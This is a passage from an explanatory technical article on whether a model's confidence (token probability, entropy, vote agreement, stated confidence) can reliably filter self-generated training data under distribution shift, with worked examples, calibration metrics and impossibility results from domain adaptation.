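# Whether a model's confidence can filter its own training data under distribution shift

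## How models choose their own training data, and what confidence means

Self-training is a family of machine-learning methods in which a model learns from its own outputs or those of an earlier version. Most models learn from examples that people have labelled, such as a photograph with the name of the object in it or a maths problem with its answer. Labels are expensive, whereas photographs and unanswered questions are cheap, so self-training treats the model's own predictions, called pseudo-labels, as if they were correct answers. Many pseudo-labels are wrong, so almost every method has a rule for deciding which to keep. A common rule, the confidence filter, keeps the ones in which the model is most confident. This helps only if confident answers are right more often than unconfident ones, a pattern that can weaken or reverse on data unlike what the model learned from.

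The procedure repeats in rounds. The model generates answers to unlabelled questions, a rule selects some of them, training makes the selected answers more likely, and the new model starts the next round. *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example. A family orders a 10-dollar appetizer and four 20-dollar main courses, then tips 20%, and the model has to work out the total. Two of its three solutions add an 18-dollar tip to 90 dollars of food and reach 108. The third leaves out the appetizer and reaches 96. A majority vote picks 108, and the two solutions that reach it become training examples. The procedure uses no answer key. If two of the three solutions had left out the appetizer, the same rule would have put 96 into the training data with the same share of the vote.

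The idea predates deep learning and has roots in 1960s statistics. In 1995 David Yarowsky used it to train a program to identify which sense of an ambiguous word was meant in a text. Avrim Blum and Tom Mitchell introduced co-training in 1998. In co-training, two classifiers look at different features of the same item, such as the words on a web page and the words of the links pointing to it, and each supplies its most confident labels as training data for the other. In 2013 Dong-Hyun Lee applied the method to deep neural networks under the name "pseudo-label".

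### What does the selecting

In image classification the usual selector is a probability threshold. A classifier gives each possible class a probability, and the image enters training only if the highest one clears a fixed bar. Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, set the bar at 0.95 for most of their experiments. Their method computes the pseudo-label on a lightly altered copy of the image (flipped or shifted) and then trains the model to give the same label to a heavily distorted copy. The loss for a single unlabelled image is

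$$\text{loss}=\begin{cases}-\log p(c\mid \text{distorted copy}) & \text{if } p(c\mid \text{lightly altered copy})\ge\tau\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $c$ is the pseudo-label, the class with the highest probability on the lightly altered copy, and $\tau$ is the threshold. The upper line is the cross-entropy, a penalty that shrinks as the model puts more probability on the pseudo-label. Training averages this loss over the unlabelled images in a batch. A rejected image adds zero, so the model learns nothing from it.

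On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, Sohn and colleagues found that raising the confidence threshold made the pseudo-labels more accurate but left fewer of them. Error was lowest at a threshold of 0.95. Raising it to 0.99 did little harm, while a low threshold reduced accuracy by more than 1.5 points. They also found that few images pass the threshold early in training and more pass later, as the model grows more confident. They regard this as an automatic curriculum that starts with easy images. It works as one only if accuracy rises along with confidence, because more images pass as confidence rises whether or not their labels are right.

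Language models need a different selector, because two worked solutions rarely match word for word. Self-consistency filtering compares only the final answers. Huang and colleagues drew 32 solutions per question from a 540-billion-parameter model, took the most common final answer, which they call "not necessarily a correct answer", and kept every solution that reached it. They set no minimum vote share for questions from their existing datasets, but kept questions the model had invented only if the answer was highly confident. The fine-tuned model scored better on reasoning tests. They had reason to expect this, because answers with a larger vote share were more often correct on the training questions of GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems.

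In *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024) set an explicit threshold on the vote share. They sampled eight solutions per maths problem and dropped the problem if the leading answer had less than half the votes. They then trained the model to prefer a solution with the leading answer over one with the rarest answer, giving more weight to pairs with a wider margin of votes. The model became more consistent after one round, so they raised the threshold for the next round to 70% on GSM8K and 60% on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. For logic puzzles whose answer is a whole grid, where exact matches are rare, two votes out of 16 were enough in the first round. A vote share therefore has no fixed meaning across tasks or even across rounds. They needed labelled problems to show that half the votes was a good threshold for the maths sets.

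The justification for voting is that mistakes are often random, and random mistakes rarely produce the same wrong answer. This reasoning doesn't apply to a mistake the model makes every time.

In *STaR* (short for Self-Taught Reasoner), Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) selected training data by whether the model's final answer was correct, regardless of how confident the model was. They began with questions whose answers they already had. They showed a 6-billion-parameter model about ten worked examples, had it write out its reasoning on thousands of questions, and kept only the reasoning that ended in the known answer. They fine-tuned the original model on this reasoning and repeated the process. Where the model failed, they gave it the correct answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that led to it, and trained on the result as if there had been no hint. Bad reasoning can still pass this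 filter by reaching the right answer by luck. On the five-option commonsense questions in their tests, a blind guess would pass one time in five.

Rejection sampling is the broader name for generating many outputs and training on the best. Which ones are best depends on the judge:

- An answer key. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, drew 100 solutions per GSM8K problem, discarded those with a wrong answer or a calculation that Python found to be wrong, and kept one solution for each distinct list of equations. This raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 35.9% to 41.7%.
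- A reward model, which is a separate model that scores outputs, usually after training on human preferences. The developers of Meta's chat models describe this version in *Llama 2* (2023): they sampled several replies to each prompt and fine-tuned on the one with the highest score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on such methods, notes that the choice of prompts and reward model is poorly documented.
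- The model's own score. *Self-Training Large Language Models with Confident Reasoning* (2025) surveys methods in which the model assesses its own outputs, several of them by confidence.

So STaR and much rejection sampling did not originally use confidence. It becomes relevant when there is no answer key. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) argue that models can surpass human performance only by training on problems whose solutions people may not know. They replace the answer key with the majority vote and reward each solution that agrees with it. Prasad and colleagues also counted votes because, they point out, a reward model may do poorly on problems unlike its own training data, and language models are poor judges of their own solutions to complex problems.

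### Four measures of confidence

"Confidence" covers several quantities, and they can disagree about the same answer.

The most direct measure of confidence is probability. For an image classifier, this is the probability of the top class. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word). *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) takes the geometric mean of these probabilities over the answer's tokens, so that long answers are not at a disadvantage. A variant is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and use the probability of "True".

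Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over all the options:

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

Entropy is zero when one option has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log K$, when all $K$ options are equally likely. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) converts entropy into a confidence score by dividing it by $\log K$ and subtracting the result from one. The paper also tests the margin, which is the gap between the top two probabilities. The two scores can rank the same questions differently. Suppose a model answers two questions with four options each. On the first, it splits its probability evenly between two options and rules out the rest. On the second, it gives one option a half and the other three a sixth each. The top probability is 0.5 on both questions, but the first has the higher entropy-based confidence (0.50 against 0.10) and the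 lower margin (0 against 0.33). A filter that kept only the higher-scoring question would keep the first if it used entropy and the second if it used the margin.

Agreement among samples is the share of sampled solutions that give the most common answer. With $m$ samples $a_1,\dots,a_m$ and majority answer $\hat a$, it is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}[a_i=\hat a]$$

Measuring confidence by the share of sampled solutions that agree on an answer requires no access to the model's internal probabilities. However, the measure is coarse, since eight samples allow only multiples of one eighth, and the model must generate a full solution for each vote.

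The last measure is the percentage chance the model gives, when prompted, that its answer is correct. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) averages this percentage over the samples that gave the majority answer.

### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can be good in two separate ways. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. In the example of Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should include 80 correct ones. Formally, with $\hat Y$ the prediction, $Y$ the true label and $\hat P$ the confidence, perfect calibration means

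$$P(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat P = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

The usual summary of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

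Discrimination is how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones, regardless of the absolute confidence values. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 is no better than chance, and below 0.5 wrong answers tend to have higher confidence than correct ones.

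Six answers are enough to separate the two properties. Three are correct, and three different scores rate them:

| Answer | Correct? | Flat score | Overconfident score | Middling score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.50 | 0.99 | 2/3 |
| 2 | yes | 0.50 | 0.98 | 2/3 |
| 3 | yes | 0.50 | 0.97 | 1/3 |
| 4 | no | 0.50 | 0.96 | 2/3 |
| 5 | no | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1/3 |
| 6 | no | 0.50 | 0.94 | 1/3 |
| ECE (ten bins) | | 0 | 0.465 | 0 |
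| AUROC | | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.67 |

The flat score is perfectly calibrated, because half the answers are right, but it is useless for choosing among them. The overconfident score is about 96% when only 50% of the answers are right, yet it ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) calls calibration and ranking "fully orthogonal". *Beyond ECE* (2026) shows the same with a flat score and an oracle that gives 1 to correct predictions and 0 to wrong ones, both of which have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero.

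How much calibration and ranking matter depends on the filter. A threshold of 0.9 keeps all six answers under the overconfident score, though half are wrong, and keeps none under the other two scores. A rule that keeps the top half selects three correct answers out of three with the overconfident score, two out of three with the middling score, and a random three with the flat score. An absolute threshold therefore depends on calibration, while a top-fraction rule depends only on ranking. Recalibrating a score without changing the order of the answers changes neither its AUROC nor which answers a top-fraction rule keeps. One weakness of a top-fraction rule is that, unlike a threshold, it always keeps some answers, even when the whole batch is wrong.

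Real confidence scores are closest to the middling column. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) reviewed published results on factual questions and found AUROC mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. It then simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. Cutting the error rate to 5% meant discarding 52% of the model's correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it was negligible only at 0.95 or above. The paper is about models that decline to answer, but the same arithmetic applies to filtering training data. A strict filter discards the correct answers with the lowest confidence, which are presumably the ones the model could learn most from.

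No measure of confidence is best in every test. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), the 4-billion-parameter model Gemma 3 stated the highest available confidence 97.7% of the time but got only 57.2% of the answers right. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, compared with 0.701 for the entropy of its output. Stated confidence works better in larger reasoning models. Del and colleagues tested three of them on maths and found an average AUROC of 0.713 from a single stated percentage. With eight samples, stated confidence reached 0.814 and agreement 0.794, while a plain average of the two measures reached 0.842 with only two samples. On 50 graduate-level science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found agreement slightly ahead of stated confidence and the true-or-false check, but the differences were too small to be conclusive with so few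 questions.

Even a single confidence measure can give different values for the same answer, depending on the prompt. Kim and Kang fixed the answers of five open models on four datasets and measured the token probability of each answer after different prompts. The average rose from 0.149 after the bare question to 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. The ranking of answers also changed, and AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757. Reusing a confidence threshold in another pipeline therefore requires reusing the prompt.

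### Kinds of distribution shift

All these figures describe a score on a particular body of data. Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to fit a model, or its threshold, and the data the model now receives. *Shift Happens* (2021) defines it as any change in the joint distribution $P(X,Y)$ of inputs $X$ and correct labels $Y$. Statisticians classify shifts by which part of that distribution changes, and *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) lists covariate, prior probability and concept shift as the three main types. A slightly different grouping is useful for confidence filters.

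Covariate shift is the familiar case, in which the model meets new kinds of input. The distribution of inputs, $P(X)$, changes, but the right answer to any given input stays the same. For language models, *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) mentions changes in language, subject area, vocabulary and style. The confidence threshold was set on inputs the model knew well, so its error rate on the new ones is unknown until someone measures it.

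Harder questions also count formally as new inputs, but they can make voting less accurate than a single sample. Suppose that a model solves a problem 30% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 70%. A vote over many samples will almost always choose the wrong answer, because it converges on the population majority, the most common answer across unlimited samples. The wrong answer's vote share settles near 70%, well above a threshold of one half. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that a 64-sample vote was less accurate than a single sample on most of the hard science problems it gave to small models. Neither agreement nor token entropy, measured on a few samples, could identify the problems where voting would help.

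In label shift, also called prior probability shift, classes become more or less common, but the examples within each class look the same as before. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of a pandemic, during which the same symptoms are more likely to indicate the disease. The opposite change, in which the disease becomes rarer, is more dangerous for a filter. Suppose a symptom appears in 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones, and a hospital fits a classifier during an outbreak, when half its patients are sick. A patient with the symptom then has a 0.4/0.45, or 89%, probability of being sick. After the outbreak, when only one patient in twenty is sick, that probability is 0.04/0.135, or 30%. The classifier still gives 89%, so every patient with the symptom passes a confidence threshold of 85%.

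In concept shift, the right answer changes. The same survey describes a lung pattern in chest X-rays that doctors might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards. A model that learned the old label would still assign bacterial pneumonia as the pseudo-label, with the same confidence as before.

Confidence can be too low or too high when a question has no single determinate answer. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) compares questions that have several right answers with questions that leave out something essential. When a model is asked to "Name a river in France", its samples scatter over the Loire, the Rhône and the Seine, so it looks uncertain and a filter throws out correct answers. "Who won the election?" leaves out the country and year. On questions like this, the model in the experiments tended to settle on one reading and answer consistently. Its uncertainty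 was therefore lower than on questions it got wrong, and the filter would keep an arbitrary guess about what the question meant. In some models, stated confidence was a better indicator of the missing information than agreement among samples. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) concludes that uncertainty scores, even in combination, do not separate an ambiguous question from a gap in the model's knowledge, and adds a separate classifier for ambiguity. Where people do not agree on an answer, as in many ethical dilemmas, a vote among the model's samples still produces a score, but there is no correctness label from which to compute ECE or AUROC.

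## What a confidence threshold can and cannot guarantee on new data

How many of the answers that pass a confidence threshold are correct depends on how often the model is right to begin with, and on how much more often its correct answers pass than its wrong ones. Bayes' rule combines the two. Let $a$ be the model's accuracy on all the data, $r$ the share of its correct answers that pass the threshold, and $f$ the share of its wrong answers that pass. A fraction $ar$ of all answers is both correct and above the threshold, and a fraction $(1-a)f$ is wrong and above it. The precision of the kept data, meaning the share of passing answers that are correct, is therefore

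$$\text{precision}=\frac{ar}{ar+(1-a)f}$$

Three invented cases show how a shift can change it:

| Data | $a$ | $r$ | $f$ | Share that passes | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar questions | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.07 | 57% | 98% |
| Harder questions | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.07 | 26% | 81% |
| Harder questions, confident errors | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 36% | 42% |

Out of 1,000 familiar questions, the model gets 800 right, and 560 of those answers pass the confidence filter along with 14 wrong ones. When only accuracy falls, the filter still works fairly well, passing 210 correct answers and 49 wrong ones. When the model also becomes confident in its errors, 150 correct answers pass with 210 wrong ones, so it trains mostly on its mistakes.

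The same formula is simpler in terms of odds:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}}=\frac{a}{1-a}\times\frac{r}{f}$$

The filter multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by $r/f$, so it improves on keeping everything only when $r$ exceeds $f$. If the two are equal, precision equals accuracy and the filter only shrinks the dataset, and if $r$ is smaller, the kept data are worse than the unfiltered data. Even a filter that helps can leave mostly wrong answers, as in the bottom row, where it raises the share of correct answers from 30% to 42%. The ratio needed to reach a given precision also grows quickly as accuracy falls. For 90% precision, $r$ must be 2.25 times $f$ at an accuracy of 0.80, but 21 times $f$ at an accuracy of 0.30.

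Without labels, the developer sees only the share of the data that passes the threshold. In the table, this share drops to 26% when the questions get harder, but only to 36% when the model also becomes confident in its errors, so the more damaging shift looks milder. In *Improving self-training under distribution shifts via anchored confidence with theoretical guarantees*, Joo and Klabjan (2024) describe the situation in the bottom row, where many pseudo-labels are wrong even above a high threshold, as the usual difficulty for self-training under distribution shift.

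### Rescaling the scores or raising the threshold

A developer who suspects overconfidence can rescale the scores. The common method, temperature scaling, divides a classifier's raw scores by a single constant, chosen on labelled data, before converting them to probabilities. If a shift inflates every confidence score but keeps the answers in the same order, some cut-off on the inflated scores separates correct answers from wrong ones as well as the old threshold did. Rescaling moves that cut-off back to the old threshold, say 0.9, which then works as it did before the shift.

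Rescaling confidence scores cannot fix how they rank answers. If confidence no longer helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones, the only calibrated rescaling gives every answer the same score. For a model that is right 30% of the time, that score is 0.30, so a threshold of 0.9 lets through no wrong answers but also leaves no training data.

With more than two classes, temperature scaling can slightly change how inputs rank by confidence. Suppose a classifier gives one image probabilities of 0.50, 0.50 and almost zero, and another 0.55, 0.225 and 0.225. Dividing the raw scores by two leaves the first image's top probability at 0.50 but lowers the second's to 0.44, so the first image now ranks higher. Such changes may help or hurt, but a single constant cannot correct errors that affect only some kinds of input. The constant must also suit the new data. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues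 (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, point out that a network calibrated on its original data is generally not calibrated on kinds of data it has not seen before.

A relative threshold avoids the problem of inflated scores. Joo and Klabjan accept a prediction when its confidence is above a running average of the model's recent confidence, reasoning that more confident predictions are often still more accurate after a shift. But their error guarantee also assumes that an input's relatively confident predictions, averaged over the rounds of training, are right more than half the time. At the 42% precision in the bottom row of the table, the typical input would fail that condition.

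Raising the threshold makes pseudo-labels more accurate if accuracy keeps rising with confidence all the way to the top, but otherwise it can make them less accurate. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 600 right. Of the 100 answers with confidence above 0.95, only 30 are correct, because a systematic mistake produces most of them. Of the 400 answers between 0.80 and 0.95, 330 are correct, and of the remaining 500, 240 are. A threshold of 0.80 raises precision from 60% to 72%, but a threshold of 0.95 cuts it to 30%, half the precision with no filter. The AUROC over the three bands is 0.58, so confidence still ranks answers better than chance overall. AUROC averages over all the answers, so it can be above chance even when most of the answers that a strict filter keeps are wrong.

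Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, worked out when a higher threshold helps and when it hurts. They give each prediction a margin, which is its confidence if the prediction is correct and minus its confidence if it is wrong. (For two classes, their confidence score is zero when the model gives each class a probability of one half.) If $F(\tau)$ is the share of predictions with a margin of at most $\tau$, accuracy above the threshold $\tau$ is

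$$A(\tau)=\frac{1-F(\tau)}{F(-\tau)+1-F(\tau)}$$

The numerator counts confident correct answers, and $F(-\tau)$ counts confident wrong ones. Jones and colleagues assume that the distribution of margins is symmetric and meets a mild condition on its shape, which the bell curve satisfies. They prove that if the model is at least 50% accurate with no threshold, raising the threshold never lowers accuracy on the answers that pass it, and that below 50%, raising the threshold never improves that accuracy.

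For instance, if the margins follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, accuracy is 69% with no threshold, 82% at a threshold of 1 and 91% at a threshold of 2. If a shift moves the mean to −0.5, accuracy falls to 31%, 18% and 9%, so a higher threshold now leaves a larger share of errors in the filtered data.

The theorem depends on the symmetry. In the first table, the model's accuracy on the harder questions is only 30%, yet the filter raises precision to 81% because most of the wrong answers have low confidence. This is plausible when a model spreads its probability roughly evenly over many wrong answers, but less plausible when it has learned a misleading shortcut.

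Jones and colleagues found both patterns in trained models. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, they trained a classifier to recognise hair colour, which correlates with gender in the data, and grouped the photographs by hair colour and gender. As the threshold rose, average accuracy rose, but accuracy fell in the group where it was lowest, having started below 50%. On a set of bird photographs and a set of chest X-rays, accuracy in the worst group started above 50%, then rose with the threshold before falling. These groups were already present in the original data. If a distribution shift made the worst group more common, its low accuracy, which the average conceals, would become the main problem.

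### Majority votes: wrong majorities and sampling noise

When confidence is measured by agreement among samples instead of by probability, a developer can also draw more samples, but this removes only one of two kinds of error. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two exactly for questions with two possible answers. Test-time reinforcement learning trains a language model on unlabelled test questions, using the model's own majority votes as the answers.

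Let $\rho$ be the probability that a single sample is correct. The population majority is right if $\rho$ is above one half and wrong if it is below. Set $B=0$ in the first case and $B=1$ in the second. Let $V_m$ be the probability that a vote of $m$ samples picks a different answer from the population majority, purely through sampling noise. The probability $U_m$ that the pseudo-label is wrong is then

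$$U_m=B+(1-2B)V_m$$

If the population majority is right, $U_m=V_m$, and sampling noise is the only source of error. If it is wrong, $U_m=1-V_m$, and sampling noise is the only way to get a correct label. Wang and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, to limit the noise:

$$V_m\le \exp\!\left(-2m\left(\rho-\tfrac12\right)^2\right)$$

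Because the difference from one half enters as a square, the bound is the same for $\rho=0.6$ and $\rho=0.4$. The pseudo-labels are not:

| Samples in the vote | Label correct if $\rho=0.6$ | Label correct if $\rho=0.4$ | Bound on sampling noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 98% |
| 9 | 73% | 27% | 84% |
| 65 | 95% | 5% | 27% |
| 257 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | 0.6% |

The bound is loose, since the true noise with 65 samples is about 5%, but it correctly implies that noise falls exponentially with the number of samples. But where the model is usually wrong, each added sample makes a correct pseudo-label less likely.

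More samples also make the wrong label look more trustworthy. Whether $\rho$ is 0.6 or 0.4, two separate votes on the same question agree about 61% of the time with nine samples each and about 90% of the time with 65. Repeating a vote therefore shows a developer how stable the answer is but not whether it is right. The winning answer's share of the vote doesn't show whether it is right either, because it settles near 60% in both cases.

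As the number of samples per question grows, the error rate of the pseudo-labels over a whole dataset approaches the share of questions whose population majority is wrong. That share also appears in Wang and colleagues' bound on the error of the model trained on the votes, and adding samples per question or adding questions doesn't shrink it. They call a wrong population majority "generally unidentifiable" without outside supervision, and their training method addresses only the effects of sampling noise.

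In one of their training runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter model started with 0.8% of its sampled solutions correct on AIME25, a set of 30 hard competition problems. As the model trained on its own votes, agreement among its samples rose steadily to nearly 100%, while almost none of the pseudo-labels were correct. Its accuracy ended at zero. A filter on agreement would have accepted more and more of this data as training went on.

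Most questions have more than two possible answers, which makes voting more forgiving. A model that is right 30% of the time still has the correct population majority if its errors scatter over many answers. Requiring a large share of the vote then gives real protection, provided that the errors don't concentrate. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Simplify, Agree, Distill*, prove a bound for a simple problem that the model solves with probability at least $\tfrac12+\gamma$. The probability that one particular wrong answer takes a share $\tau$ or more of $K$ attempts is at most

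$$\exp\!\left(-2K\left(\tau-\tfrac12+\gamma\right)^2\right)$$

If a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time and the filter requires 75% of its attempts to agree, the chance that a wrong answer passes is at most about 14% with eight independent attempts and one in ten million with 65. Chen and colleagues note that their assumptions exclude systematic errors. If the model gives the same wrong answer 80% of the time, that answer would pass in about 86% of votes with 65 attempts.

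They drew eight attempts from Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on each of 29,434 maths problems, with each attempt counting as a vote for its answer. When the leading answer had at least half the votes, it was correct 87% of the time. On 9,218 of the problems, it had six votes or fewer. No answer had half the votes on 28% of these, and on the rest the leading answer was correct only 69% of the time. These figures imply an accuracy of about 93% when seven or eight attempts agreed, so agreement did help separate correct labels from incorrect ones on this set. Harder sets have worse labels before any filtering, as *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the share of questions with a wrong majority rises sharply with difficulty.

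### Why unlabelled data cannot reveal which case holds

A developer with only unlabelled new data can count the answers that pass the filter and study the inputs and the model's scores in any detail, but cannot determine the filter's precision from this information. For example, the pass rate is 36% in the confident-errors case, where precision is 42%. The pass rate would also be 36% if the model's accuracy were 0.50 and the filter passed 70% of correct answers and 2% of wrong ones, but precision would then be 97%.

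No algorithm can guarantee accuracy on new data from labelled old data and unlabelled new data alone. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) show this in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*. In their simplest construction, the inputs are evenly spaced points on a line. The odd-numbered points are the old data, all with the label 0, and the even-numbered points are the new data. The even-numbered points could all have the label 0 or all have the label 1, and the learner would receive identical data in either case. Each prediction that is right in one case is wrong in the other, so the learner's two error rates on the new data add up to 1, and in at least one case it is wrong at least half the time.

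The argument applies to any learning algorithm and any number of examples. It also applies to confidence filters, because a model's confidence is the same in both worlds. Packing the points more tightly can bring the two distributions as close together as one likes. The construction also satisfies the covariate shift assumption that the correct label for a given input stays the same, because no point occurs in both datasets and so no point's label has changed. This is a worst case, and real labels rarely alternate from one point to the next, but it shows that any guarantee for a filter requires an assumption about how old and new labels relate.

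Garg and colleagues prove a matching result for the easier task of estimating a fixed classifier's accuracy. Even a developer who knows the labelled old distribution and the distribution of the new inputs perfectly can work out the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if this knowledge leaves exactly one possible rule for labelling the new inputs. If two rules remain possible, a classifier can answer 0 wherever the first rule makes the label 1 more likely than the second does, and 1 wherever the first rule makes it less likely. This classifier has a higher error under the first rule than under the second, and the developer cannot tell which error is the true one, so no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift.

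The hospital classifier from the discussion of label shift illustrates this. The share of patients with the symptom falls from 45% during the outbreak to 13.5% afterwards. If the cause is label shift, 30% of patients with the symptom are now sick, as calculated earlier. If the cause is covariate shift, fewer people with the symptom come to this hospital, but those who do are as likely to be sick as they were during the outbreak, so the figure is still 89%. The unlabelled records are the same in both cases. The "sick" pseudo-labels are less accurate under label shift, but the classifier's overall accuracy is higher, at 90% compared with 83% under covariate shift.

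The hospital could answer the question if it knew which explanation was true. Under label shift, 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones still have the symptom, so the share who are sick, $\pi$, must satisfy $0.8\pi+0.1(1-\pi)=0.135$. This gives $\pi=0.05$ without any new diagnoses. Under covariate shift, the hospital can reuse its old labelled records and weight each one by $p_{\text{new}}(x)/p_{\text{old}}(x)$, so that the kinds of patients who have become more common count for more. This second method requires every kind of new patient to appear in the old records. Practical estimators of accuracy, including one that Garg and colleagues propose, rely on assumptions of this sort, whether or not their designers state them.

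Relying on a wrong assumption about new data can be worse than making no assumption. Ben-David and colleagues describe two tasks with the same training data and the same new inputs. Reweighting the training examples to resemble the new inputs cuts a simple classifier's error from 100% to nearly zero in one task, but raises it from zero to nearly 100% in the other.

Another pair of assumptions does not require the labelling rule to stay fixed. If the old and new inputs are close, and some single classifier in a limited family does well on both distributions, then every classifier in that family has similar error rates on the two. In symbols, for any such classifier $h$,

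$$|\mathrm{Err}_{\text{new}}(h)-\mathrm{Err}_{\text{old}}(h)|\le \lambda+d$$

where $d$ measures the distance between the inputs and $\lambda$ is the lowest total error that any one classifier in the family achieves on both distributions. A developer can estimate $d$ from unlabelled data. Estimating $\lambda$ takes labels from the new distribution, which are exactly what is missing. Ben-David and colleagues show that neither half of this pair is enough alone, even with covariate shift added.

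For majority votes, the simplest sufficient assumption is that the population majority is right. *Dual Consensus* (2026) tries to weaken this assumption by adding a second model and choosing the answer with the highest harmonic mean of the two vote shares. Suppose the first model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40%, while the second gives them 20% and 50% of the time. The wrong answer scores 0.30 and the right one 0.44, so the method chooses the right answer. If the second model makes the same mistake as often as the first, the method chooses the wrong one. It therefore relies on the two models making different errors instead of on one model's accuracy, and unlabelled questions cannot confirm that assumption either.

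Such assumptions are doubtful for language models, particularly the requirement that new inputs resemble old ones closely enough to reuse their labels. A hospital that records one symptom sees the same two kinds of patient thousands of times, but a hard maths problem may have no near equivalent among the labelled ones. Ben-David and colleagues point out that when possible inputs vastly outnumber the examples, the old and new samples will rarely share an input, and almost any pattern of new labels is then consistent with covariate shift. In the later paper *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner prove that even under much stronger assumptions, the number of examples a learner needs can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, although most of those examples can be unlabelled and so easier to collect.

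A few labels from the new data remove the impossibility, because the developer can use them to measure precision directly. Checking 50 randomly chosen answers that passed the filter gives a margin of error of at most about 14 percentage points either way. That is too coarse to distinguish 90% precision from 95%, but enough to distinguish the 81% in the harder-questions case from the 42% in the confident-errors case.

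## What theory says about repeating the process

The precision of the kept data describes a single round of self-training. The updated model then generates both the answers and the confidence scores for the next round, so a wrong answer that passed the filter once is likely to pass again with a higher score. The filtering causes this, because training on an unfiltered sample of the model's own answers would leave its preferences unchanged on average.

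### How the majority answer takes over

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what happens when the selector is a majority vote. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) In reinforcement learning, a model produces solutions, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce the highly rewarded ones. Here the reward $r(y)$ is 1 if solution $y$ ends in the majority answer and 0 otherwise. For each question, the aim is to find the model $\pi$ that maximises

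$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The second term is a penalty. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution has a known form: multiply each solution's reference probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. Solutions that reach the majority answer gain a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, and the rest gain nothing. The rescaling cancels in the odds, so if the majority answer has probability $p$ before the update and $p'$ after it,

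$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=e^{1/\beta}\times\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With $\beta=1$, each full update multiplies the majority answer's odds by 2.72. If each round uses the latest model as its reference, a majority answer that starts at 40% rises to 64%, 83% and 93% over three rounds, as its odds go from 0.67 to 1.81, 4.93 and 13.4. The calculation is the same whether the answer is right or wrong. If it is wrong, and the right answer started at 30%, the right answer falls to about 3.5% after three rounds.

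Whether accuracy rises or falls over a whole dataset therefore depends on how many questions the model answers correctly more often than not. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, a model answers 60 correctly 70% of the time. On the other 40, it gives the same wrong answer 70% of the time and the right answer 30% of the time. Its accuracy starts at 54% and ends at 60%. If a distribution shift leaves only 30 questions of the first kind and 70 of the second, accuracy starts at 42% and ends at 30%.

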